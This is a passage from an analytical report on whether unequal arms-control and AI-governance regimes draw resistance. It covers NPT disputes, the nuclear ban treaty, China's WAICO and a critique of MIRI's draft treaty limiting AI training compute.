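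President Barack Obama's first term provides a rough test. In 2009 he committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, and he signed New START the following April. New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of “Disarmament versus Nonproliferation”* argues that the policy improved the "atmosphere" at Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings but changed no government's position. At its 2012 summit in Tehran, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, unanimously backed Iran's reading of the treaty. Sanctions resolutions on Iran also lost support in the UN Security Council, passing with all 15 votes in 2006 and 2007, 14 in 2008, and 12 in June 2010.

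The 2010 vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sanctions were tougher, and Brazil and Turkey, which voted against them, had just negotiated their own deal with Iran. A few years of better conduct might also be too short to repair decades of distrust. Still, advocates of linkage would have hoped for some improvement, although Knopf himself expects only a "modest" effect. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the Global South* (Herrera, Kulkarni and Garrido, 2023) warns that growing criticism from developing countries could reduce cooperation in carrying out the treaty, which is a reasonable fear but still a prediction.

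### Helping to punish others

Martha Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, argues that moderate hypocrisy lets the world's leading power keep professing its ideals while making exceptions for its interests, but that too much makes other states lose respect for it. In a *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (Farrell 2013), Farrell and Finnemore explain why hypocrisy had done the United States so little harm until then. Other countries benefited from the US-led order and could expect retaliation if they complained, so allies mostly objected in private. China and Russia objected in public, but their own records made them unconvincing.

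Farrell and Finnemore thought that leaks were ending this comfortable position. American officials had been preparing a public campaign against Chinese hacking when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed in 2013 how much hacking the United States did itself. Farrell and Finnemore wrote that the leaks had forced Washington to abandon the campaign. But Washington charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and in 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online. The revelations embarrassed the United States and probably delayed enforcement, but they didn't prevent it. A reply quoted in *More on US hypocrisy* had objected that other countries stayed loyal to the American-led order even when they opposed American actions, because turning against it could hurt them more.

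Experiments give clearer evidence, though about public opinion rather than government decisions. Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin studied "whataboutism", in which an accused government responds by pointing to the accuser's own misdeeds. In 2021 they gave 2,452 American adults two fictional news stories set in 2027, one about a country secretly funding a candidate in a French election and the other about a country abusing refugees. In both stories the United States condemned the offender and threatened to punish it. Depending on the version, the offender then declined to comment, denied the charge or accused the United States of double standards. When it accused the United States, the story added that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation.

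Approval of the US response was 18 percentage points lower when the offender cited recent, similar American conduct than when it declined to comment, and support for sanctions was 10 points lower. Citing similar conduct from decades earlier reduced approval by 13 points and support for sanctions by nine. Citing an unrelated American misdeed, the torture of terrorism suspects, reduced approval by seven points but had no significant effect on support for sanctions. The effect was about the same whether the offender was Russia or Germany, so it didn't depend on people liking the country.

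Chow and Levin attributed about a third of the lost approval to doubts that American criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights. Doubts that the United States was the right country to police others explained 12%, and a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent explained 5%. In a second experiment, with 3,200 Americans in January 2022, they tested whether replies from the US government could recover approval. No reply helped in the election story. In the refugee story, admitting fault and describing reforms recovered 11 points, which suggests that a government can limit the damage if it has changed its conduct.

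These experiments measure how Americans react to criticism of their own government. A treaty enforcer would also need support in other countries. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. Some read that the United States had accused Russia of war crimes in Ukraine, some read the same accusation from the International Criminal Court, and a control group read neither. The American accusation made people less likely to believe that Russia was guilty and less willing to support sanctions. The court's accusation generally had positive effects, but they were often too small to be statistically significant.

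Chaudoin and Lim explain this by combining what people already believe with how far they trust the accuser. In a simple version of the calculation, a reader starts with a probability p that Russia is guilty and thinks the accuser is right with probability q, whether the accused is guilty or innocent. After an accusation, her new estimate should be:

P(guilty | accused) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

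If a reader thinks a charge is 50% likely to be true and expects the accuser to be right 70% of the time, the accusation raises her estimate to 70%. If she expects the accuser to be right only 40% of the time, she treats the accusation as a reason to doubt the charge, and her estimate falls to 40%. A reader with the same distrust who began at 5% would drop only to about 3%. Distrust therefore lowers belief in the charge most among people who were undecided.

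The American accusation also made people trust the United States less, while the court's accusation made them trust the court more. So when a distrusted enforcer accuses someone, its next accusation may be less convincing. But Chaudoin and Lim tested trust in general and did not tell people about American double standards. Their respondents may have distrusted the United States for other reasons, such as its past wars or their own government's rhetoric.

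Attacking the law appears to be less effective than attacking the accuser. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) asked the American public and a smaller international group of foreign-policy professionals whether to punish a government accused of military aggression or human rights abuses. Support for punishment fell when the accused government denied the facts or claimed special circumstances, but did not change significantly when it challenged the legitimacy of international law or its institutions. International organisations could fully counter a denial, but only partly counter a claim of special circumstances. Such claims would be common under an AI treaty, because almost any government could say that a forbidden training run was essential to its security.

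People who resent a double standard may also apply one themselves. Chaudoin and Lim cite a 2024 study in Turkey, the United States and Germany, in which people wanted allies punished less harshly than adversaries for human rights abuses. But *We Only Care What You Do, Not Who You Are* reports two experiments in which an abusive government's alliance with the United States made almost no difference to support for going to war with it. The results may differ because war is a much more drastic response than most people would want against anyone.

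### What governments did over Ukraine and Gaza

The war in Ukraine showed that states can support a rule without helping to enforce it. In March 2022, 141 states voted at the UN General Assembly to condemn Russia's invasion. Brazil, Indonesia and Turkey were among them, while India and South Africa abstained. None of the five joined the Western sanctions. A 2024 brief by the Munich Security Conference, a forum on security policy, quotes Maneesh Gobin, then foreign minister of Mauritius. He said his country had voted for the resolutions on Ukraine, but he regretted that nobody applied the same standards to Mauritius's claim to the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain controlled.

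Western support for Israel during the war in Gaza strengthened the complaint. Even so, the conference's survey of nine populous countries in the Global South found that many people there still valued established international rules, according to the German broadcaster DW. Trust in Western governments as enforcers seems to have suffered most, which fits the experimental results.

It is much harder to show that this distrust kept governments from imposing sanctions. India saved money by buying discounted Russian oil, Turkey depended on Russian gas and trade, and few developing countries had ever joined Western sanctions on a major power. A government with such interests might cite double standards as a respectable excuse. The complaint could still affect close decisions, since it makes refusal easier to defend at home.

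Of the three outcomes, the evidence of harm is strongest for willingness to help enforce the rules. Hypocrisy reduces public support for punishing others, at least among Americans who have just read about it, and it probably makes some governments less willing to help. There is no comparable evidence that it keeps many states from joining treaties or leads them to break rules they would otherwise have kept.

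Even a modest loss of help from other countries could seriously weaken enforcement of an AI agreement. A ban on selling chips to a violator would depend on customs officers and data-centre regulators in many countries, and a smuggler needs only one country that doesn't check carefully. The United States could threaten to cut off chips to governments that refused to cooperate, but Hurd's account of coercion suggests that those governments might then do only as much as American officials could observe. An accusation from an international inspectorate would probably provoke less backlash than one from the US government, but going by Chaudoin and Lim's results, it would not by itself persuade many doubters to support penalties.

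## How states resist regimes they consider discriminatory

Withholding help from an enforcer is the least visible way to resist. States that consider a regime discriminatory have also refused new duties, blocked joint decisions, set up rival treaties and forums and, occasionally, left. Nearly all of them describe their resistance as a protest against unfairness, but most also gain something from it. Comparing states that share a complaint but have different things to gain is one way to separate the two motives.

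### Refusing new duties

The IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary, so a state can refuse it without breaking the NPT. At the end of 2023, about a quarter of the non-nuclear-weapon states with full safeguards had no protocol in force. Many of them have almost no nuclear industry, but Brazil and Argentina have substantial ones, and Egypt is building large power reactors.

Brazil refused to sign the IAEA's Additional Protocol, and its 2008 defence strategy ruled out any extension of its duties under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. But Brazil also has secrets to protect, because it enriches uranium in centrifuges of its own design. In 2004 it would not let inspectors see them uncovered, and the IAEA settled for a view of the surrounding pipes and valves. Under the protocol, Brazil would have to tell the agency where it makes centrifuge parts, and inspectors could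 ask to visit those sites.

Argentina has tied its position on the IAEA's Additional Protocol more to Brazil's. The two countries check each other through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. The IAEA also inspects both countries under a four-way agreement with them and ABACC. Argentina argues that these inspections already give good assurance, and that signing the protocol alone would strain a partnership that ended a nuclear rivalry. But ABACC's inspectors mainly check declared material, whereas the protocol is meant to help uncover secret work.

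Argentina and Brazil have lost little by refusing the Additional Protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, but it accepted a regional inspection arrangement as a temporary substitute. This exception clearly favored ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency.

Egyptian governments have said they will not accept further inspections while Israel stays outside the NPT with an uninspected arsenal. Egypt has also refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, for much the same reason.

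South Africa and Indonesia also criticise the nuclear powers for disarming slowly, yet both accepted the Additional Protocol, so this resentment is not enough to explain Brazil's refusal. Brazil's centrifuges and submarine programme probably account for much of the difference. Unfairness explains more of Egypt's refusal, since Egypt has no comparable technology to hide. But Egypt's complaint is still hard to separate from self-interest, because a neighbour's nuclear weapons would worry it under any treaty.

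### Blocking consensus

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. This gives each of the 191 members a veto, whether or not the treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences were the first two in a row to end without an agreed document. The 2026 conference also ended without one.

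The 2015 dispute went back to a bargain struck in 1995, when members made the treaty permanent and also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which Arab governments had wanted because of Israel. In 2010 members agreed to hold a conference on such a zone in 2012, but it never took place, and Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting in protest in 2013. The 2015 draft set a new deadline of March 2016 for the conference. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft, which spared Israel, a non-member, from pressure to attend. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final text because it referred to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian forces had occupied.

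The 2026 NPT review conference opened in New York on 27 April, two months after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle to agreement was a sentence in paragraph 15 of the draft saying that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the association's reporters that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to accept this, and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that he would not put the draft forward. He said that no single state had blocked it, and that paragraph 15 was a very important reason for the failure but not the only one.

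Iran had a reasonable complaint about the draft. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had removed their concern about North Korea's weapons and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. The final version therefore named Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, but not North Korea, which had left the treaty and built several dozen. But negotiators had also deleted a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", and Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the sites that the United States had bombed in 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). A government in that position would resist being named even if the rest of the text were fair.

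Nuclear powers blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022, joined in 2015 by their ally Canada. They acted out of ordinary national interest, to protect a friendly state or themselves from criticism. The consensus rule gives weak states an equal veto, but strong states have used it at least as effectively.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames regional disputes for all three failures and argues that review conferences should not focus on such disputes. That would make it easier to agree on a final document. But the Middle East resolution was part of the deal to extend the treaty permanently, so Arab governments could fairly see its removal from the agenda as another broken promise.

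A third failure does less immediate damage to the regime than Viet's word "disastrous" suggests, because every member's legal duties continue without a final document and delegates still voiced general support for the treaty. But members lose a way to agree on anything new. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found them still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. This kind of deadlock could be more serious for an AI treaty, because a training-compute threshold would need regular revision, and under a consensus rule one government could block changes to an outdated threshold to protect its own companies.

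### A rival treaty

States without nuclear weapons could not make the nuclear powers disarm through the NPT, so many of them wrote another treaty. The campaign began with the humanitarian initiative. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 at which scientists, doctors and relief workers described what nuclear explosions would do to cities, the climate and food supplies. These effects would cross borders, so countries without the bomb could argue that, as potential victims, they should have a say in its future.

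On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The treaty forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another state's. It gives no class of members special rights. A nuclear-armed state may join if it agrees to a timetable for destroying its weapons, with verification.

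The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021. By late 2025 it had 74 members, and another 25 states had signed without ratifying. It has not removed any warheads, because it binds only its members and no nuclear-armed state has joined. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join. The treaty has given its members a regular meeting that the nuclear powers cannot block, and it has put some pressure on American allies. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first two meetings but skipped the third, in 2025.

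Opponents of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons feared that it would draw support away from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). No state has left the NPT to join the ban treaty, and the ban treaty's members must keep their existing safeguards. However, the ban treaty does not require the Additional Protocol, so it did nothing to close the gap in safeguards left by states that refuse the Protocol.

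Resentment and principle explain support for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons better than material interest does. Members receive no technology or money for joining, and in 2020 the United States urged some of them in writing to withdraw. Joining also required little change from most members, since many already belonged to regional nuclear-free zones. Signing would be a sacrifice for states that rely on American nuclear protection, and they have not joined. They include Japan, which has long campaigned for disarmament.

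### Leaving

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It first gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors found signs that it had hidden plutonium and asked to see two more sites. It suspended the notice one day before the required three months ended, and in January 2003 it claimed that it had only that one day left to wait. Other members have never agreed on whether this was legal.

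North Korea accused the IAEA of serving American policy, but it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty when inspectors were close to uncovering its violations, and it tested a bomb three years after leaving. Its wish for a weapon explains the timing better than unfair treatment does. The governments now leaving the International Criminal Court also have mixed motives, since they complain of bias but also fear prosecution or face American pressure.

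Withdrawal could be more tempting under an AI treaty than under the NPT. The NPT requires three months' notice, which is about as long as a large training run takes. If an AI treaty copied that notice period, a government could start a forbidden run on the day it gave notice and have nearly finished before other members agreed on a response.

### China's AI organisation

There is no binding AI treaty to refuse, block or leave, so discontented governments have mainly looked for other forums. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more signed at the end of the month. By 9 November there were 38 founding members. China had become the first to ratify and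 was still helping to set up the organisation, Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

According to Magliveras (2026), the charter covers only civilian AI. The organisation is to match supply with demand among members, train officials and engineers, align technical standards, encourage open-source development and promote global governance alongside the UN. None of these functions involves inspecting data centres, limiting training runs or penalising anyone. Any state may apply to join, and a member may leave after giving a year's notice.

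WAICO's Council, made up of all members, is to decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the membership, so with 38 members, as few as 18 could carry a decision. China has no veto, though as founder, host and probably a major funder it could still have the most influence. WAICO is a rival forum but has no binding rules so far. Magliveras thinks it might eventually produce some, which its members could then cite against limits written in Washington.

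Chinese officials present the World AI Cooperation Organization as a response to exclusion. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi describes it as an answer to the call of the Global South, and Guterres, who attended, says that "every nation needs a seat at the table". But members also have practical reasons to join. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová argues that members are attracted by the AI capabilities they might receive. She expects China to gain partners, support for its positions at the UN and openings for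 its AI products. In the same collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 warns that training and standards could spread a model of AI governance built around state control of information.

### The United Nations and New Delhi

Governments that want a voice without joining a Chinese-led body can use the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Neither can make binding rules. Even so, the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's 40 members in February 2026, arguing that the UN was exceeding its mandate. Only Paraguay joined it. The objection fits the United States' wider opposition to global AI governance, and shows that a powerful state may resist a forum because the forum treats its members equally.

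The declaration from that month's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was also non-binding. A Bloomberg column carried by Mint called it "empty language" that governments could sign without changing anything. The columnist wanted middle powers such as India, Brazil and Canada to make access to their markets conditional on safety commitments. That would give them some leverage over American and Chinese developers only if they acted together, and so far they have chosen different partners.

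### Why Global South states choose differently

*World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an article on the entertainment site Supercar Blondie, lists WAICO's first signatories. Together with Fudan University's list of later signatories, it allows a comparison with the nuclear disputes.

| Country | Additional Protocol in force, end of 2023 | Nuclear ban treaty, late 2025 | Signed WAICO agreement by end of July 2026 |
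|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | No | Not signed | No |
| Brazil | No | Signed, not ratified | Yes |
| Egypt | No | Not signed | No |
| India | Yes, a limited version | Not signed | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Member | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Member | Yes |
| Mexico | Yes | Member | No |
| South Africa | Yes | Member | Yes |

Countries that resist one unequal regime do not always resist others, which suggests that a general resentment of such regimes does not drive their choices. India made the best-known case against the NPT's two classes of states, but it has joined the US-led Pax Silica partnership. Egypt, by contrast, refused extra inspections and signed neither of the newer agreements, while South Africa accepted the inspections and signed both.

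American chip controls don't explain who joined WAICO either. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia signed in July, four months before the United States added them to its list of countries with a high risk of diversion. The abandoned American plan to cap chip imports might have annoyed them, but it would have applied to India and Mexico too.

Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, according to The Standard. It borders China and has minerals that American companies want, so it has good reason to deal with both sides. Singapore and Australia have not joined WAICO, but they were discussing AI cooperation with Chinese leaders days after signing the San Francisco Declaration. Self-interest explains these choices better than resentment does, although the complaint about exclusion probably helped China recruit members.

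Countries with ties to both the United States and China could weaken a penalty imposed by either. If the United States cut off chips to a WAICO member over a forbidden training run, that member could ask China for replacements through WAICO, whose tasks include matching supply with demand. How much this would help depends on China's chip industry, which currently struggles to meet domestic demand.

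## The argument that regimes need privileged great powers

States that refuse new nuclear duties or set up rival forums usually ask for equal terms. Realists, who expect power and interests to shape international politics more than law does, reply that a regime on equal terms would not work. They make three claims. A great power can stay out of any agreement it dislikes, because nobody can force it to join. Only great powers can make other states comply. Equal terms would drive great powers away, because they would give up more than anyone else and weaker states could outvote them. If all three claims hold for AI, no limit on it will work without privileges for the United States and China.

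### From the League of Nations to the UN veto

Hedley Bull argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that great powers contribute to international order by managing their relations with one another and using their dominance over smaller states. In return, other states accept that great powers have special rights and duties. Bull also warned great powers against spelling out their full privileges, because doing so would cause more resentment than the order could withstand.

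Gerry Simpson's *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004) uses the term "legalised hegemony" for arrangements that write the superior position of great powers into law. The clearest example is the UN Security Council, where five members hold vetoes. Stephen Krasner's *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) suggests that leaving such privileges out of an agreement's text would change little. Krasner found that rulers have long professed respect for one another's sovereignty and violated it when they had the power and a reason.

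Defenders of the veto often contrast the UN with the League of Nations, founded after the First World War. The League gave great powers permanent seats on its council, but most votes had to be unanimous, so a small member could block a decision as easily as a large one. The United States never joined, and Japan, Germany and Italy left in the 1930s. When governments met in San Francisco in 1945 to write the UN Charter, Australia led an attempt to narrow the veto. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told the smaller states that they could defeat the veto only by destroying the Charter, and tore up a copy. The US Senate then approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2, and none of the five permanent members has ever left.

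The League is weaker evidence than it looks, because equal terms were not the Senate's main objection to it. Many senators opposed a commitment to defend other members' territory, and in one of their reservations they objected that the British Empire would have six votes to America's one. The UN's founders kept the great powers in partly by giving up on enforcement against them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Security Council could not act against it because Russia vetoed the resolution.

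The Chemical Weapons Convention is a counterexample to the claim that equal terms drive great powers away, since the United States, Russia and China all joined it. However, chemical weapons had limited military value for them by the 1990s, so great powers may accept equal terms mainly when they have little to lose.

### Superpower collusion behind the NPT

The history of the NPT supports the claim about enforcement. Bell (2023), summarising earlier research, reports that the United States pressured its allies, persuaded reluctant states to sign the treaty, and worked with the Soviet Union to build the regime.

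In a 2015 article, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) needed the superpowers to collude in forcing some states to comply, which was feasible only because most others complied voluntarily as part of a bargain. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, explain that collusion let the superpowers share the burden of enforcement and kept either from exploiting the other, for example by letting its own allies acquire nuclear weapons while its rival restrained theirs. Coe and Vaynman found support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it.

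The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a contributor to the same forum, thinks they give too much weight to France's quarrels with NATO and China's break with the Soviet Union. In his view, the superpowers cooperated mainly because each could by then destroy the other, and because Moscow feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. If Nuti is right, the United States and China would cooperate on AI once neither expected to win the race. American officials still say they want to stay ahead, so the precedent may not yet apply.

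The realist argument has problems on either account. If enforcement is practical only when most states comply willingly, privileges that alienate ordinary members make it harder. Privileges may also fail to attract the great powers. France and China qualified for the NPT's privileged status as nuclear-weapon states from the start, but neither joined until 1992.

The treaty also restrained the privileged states much less than everyone else. According to Robichaud's Asterisk article, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. A similar result for AI would defeat the purpose of a frontier limit, because the leading powers are the most able to build the dangerous systems. A regime that depends on great-power cooperation can also weaken when that cooperation does. Rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is already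 eroding the nuclear regime, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*.

### When would a state join?

A simple rule makes the realist argument easier to examine. A state joins an agreement if:

benefit − cost ≥ outside option

The cost is what the state gives up by complying, and the outside option is how well it would do by staying out. The table applies the rule to two hypothetical states, in arbitrary units.

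| State | Terms | Benefit | Cost | Benefit minus cost | Outside option | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great power | Equal | 10 | 8 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Great power | Privileged | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Weaker state | Equal | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Weaker state | Great power privileged | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | No |

The great power joins only if it gets a privilege, as realists expect. But the privilege makes the agreement less valuable to the weaker state, perhaps because the great power can keep building dangerous systems, so the weaker state leaves. The great power may then leave too, because its benefit depends on how many others comply. If departures cut that benefit from 10 to below 9, it would do better outside the agreement.

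Other states can change the great power's outside option, which realists tend to treat as fixed. They could close their markets to its AI products until it joined, much as Macron proposed for states outside the Paris Call. If that lowered its outside option from 5 to 2, it would accept equal terms. This would take a large group of countries willing to go without those products.

The great power could also keep the weaker state in by paying it. A payment worth 0.5, in technology or money, would be just enough for both to join, leaving the great power with 5.5 and the weaker state with 2. The great power could afford to pay two such states but not three.

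The great power could give up less by threatening to cut off chips to non-members, which might lower the weaker state's outside option from 2 to 1. The weaker state would then join for a return of 1.5, although it had been better off outside before the threat. A regime could reach nearly universal membership this way without most members thinking its terms fair, and they would have good reason to leave once they could make their own chips.

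### The case for self-restraint

In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry studied how the winners of major wars built new international orders. He argued that a leading state can make its position last longer by limiting its own power. Weaker states have less reason to fear domination or combine against it if it accepts binding institutions and gives them a voice. The leading state gives up some immediate advantages, but relies less on coercion and keeps some influence after its relative power declines. His best-known example is NATO, which outlived the Soviet threat that produced it.

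If Ikenberry is right, a great power that looks decades ahead would count future cooperation among its benefits. But NATO's survival is mixed evidence for his argument, because the allies also wanted American military protection and the postwar order included the Security Council veto. His argument therefore gives great powers a reason to limit their privileges, but not necessarily to give them all up.

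His argument may also be less persuasive to a government with a lead in AI. A country has reason to build goodwill if it expects to decline slowly, but a government that believed advanced AI would soon give it permanent dominance would not expect to need it.

### Equal limits under a council of two

The most detailed AI proposal to give great powers special authority comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen draft articles. The training limits would apply to every member, but the governing body would initially contain only the United States and China.

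Under Article IV, no member may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a model made before the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the higher limit by mid-2025, and their owners could keep using them, a form of grandfathering. Members would also have 120 days to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities.

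Unlike the NPT, the draft exempts no great power from its central prohibition. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), an essay about the proposal, stresses this difference because the institute wants to stop superpowers as well as terrorists from developing dangerous AI.

The inequality is in who makes the decisions:

- The two council members decide by consensus, and each can veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement day to day.
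- They appoint the body's head and can also remove that person.
- A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country could stop an Indian company's run, but India could not stop theirs.
- The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. Other members have no such right.
- An amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees. The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment, but they can't impose one.

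The council members would also pay the regular budget, and they could admit new members or invite others to the council's discussions. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's board, which oversees nuclear safeguards. The comparison makes their design look better than it is, because the IAEA's board has 35 members and none has a veto.

Scher and colleagues justify the structure by pointing to where frontier AI is developed. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They also want the group of decision-makers to be small enough to change the rules quickly. The estimates are a good reason to put the United States and China at the centre of an agreement, and also to care whether other countries find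 it acceptable, since the two-country pause would not last long without them.

The draft's main premise weakens the case for its privileges. Scher and colleagues expect governments to agree only once they understand that superintelligence could kill everyone. A government that believed this would value its outside option much less. In the example above, a great power whose outside option fell from 5 to 1 would join on equal terms for a return of 2. The greater the shared fear, the less a great power should need a veto to persuade it to join. It might still insist on one because it distrusted the inspectors or because the other members could not refuse.

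### Non-members and states that leave

The draft also puts countries that stay out at a severe disadvantage. Only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them, and members would enforce this with export controls and, where necessary, sanctions. Article XII authorises "Protective Actions" against any country, member or not, when there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or preparing to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military force.

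A member may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but first it has to surrender its covered chips and chip-making equipment or make them unusable. After leaving, it would remain open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence. This deals with a weakness of the NPT, which let North Korea keep what it had built as a member. But only a state that others can coerce would have to comply. If the United States withdrew and kept its data centres, no inspector could remove them.

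Scher and colleagues can defend these terms by assuming that one dangerous system anywhere could kill everybody. A country that never signed would then still threaten those that had, and its consent would matter less. But most governments don't share this assumption. To them, an agreement that let two powers take the chips of non-members would look like a technology monopoly backed by force.

### If a council member cheated

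If American intelligence discovered that a Chinese developer was training a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit, the United States would notify China under Article XI. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The United States could then ask the council for a challenge inspection, which China could block. Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default, so an inspection would go ahead only if both council members agreed.

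China could also block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. Without that finding, the council could not order China to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. The articles do not require an accused member to give up its vote.

The United States would therefore have to act alone. It could refuse to approve China's smaller training runs, restrict trade or, as a last resort, take Protective Actions. The agreement would forbid China from retaliating against a measured attack that met Article XII's conditions, but no American president could rely on that after bombing a nuclear-armed rival. Scher and colleagues mention "killswitches" that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. This option would be less violent, but they leave it out of their draft.

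Other members would be in a much weaker position. Brazil could complain about an American violation, but the United States would help judge the complaint. Brazil would have the same written right as China to take Protective Actions, but not the means to use it. If the United States attacked a Brazilian data centre on poor evidence, the council would review the attack, but the United States could veto a finding against itself.

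Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as historical precedents for Protective Actions. None of these targeted a great power, which suggests that force would probably fall on weaker states.

The two council members might also agree to overlook each other's violations. They would not have to break the rules, because the technical body may permit larger training runs for activities that its head considers safe, as long as neither council member objects. The AI draft would need the United States and China to restrain each other as well as other countries, unlike the case that Coe and Vaynman studied, in which the superpowers only had to restrain other countries. Collusion could make that mutual restraint less likely.

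In *The Coalition*, MIRI prefers to compare an AI agreement to an alliance of rivals against a common enemy, like that of the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the United States and China could never cooperate. It is less helpful on enforcement, because Germany was outside the wartime alliance, while the most capable potential violators of an AI agreement would be running it. MIRI concedes in the essay that the AI threat is not external in the way a hostile state is.

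### The same treaty without a veto

A related draft shows that neither the training limits nor the use of force depends on a two-country council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website to accompany a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same numerical limits and almost the same article on Protective Actions, but its council has fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have guaranteed seats, and all the treaty's members elect the other ten. Each council member has one vote, and none has a veto.

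Eight votes would be enough to approve a challenge inspection in the United States or China. The inspectorate would keep the details of declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. It would then give every member enough information to judge the case. Weaker states would therefore have a real part in deciding who had cheated.

A majority vote still could not make the United States open a data centre to inspectors, but it would give other governments an official finding to act on. The two-member council could never issue such a finding against a member that objected. Whether the United States or China would accept majority voting is unknown. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only on terms that suit their national interests, and being outvoted on an inspection would be a serious setback for either government.

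### Chips for Peace and *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition that would start with the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier developers to common standards, share the benefits of AI, and restrict non-members' access to chips and cloud computing. The plan is less coercive than MIRI's because it threatens outsiders with exclusion rather than military attack. O'Keefe wants most states to be eligible if they accept the coalition's terms, and he leaves open whether only democracies should qualify.

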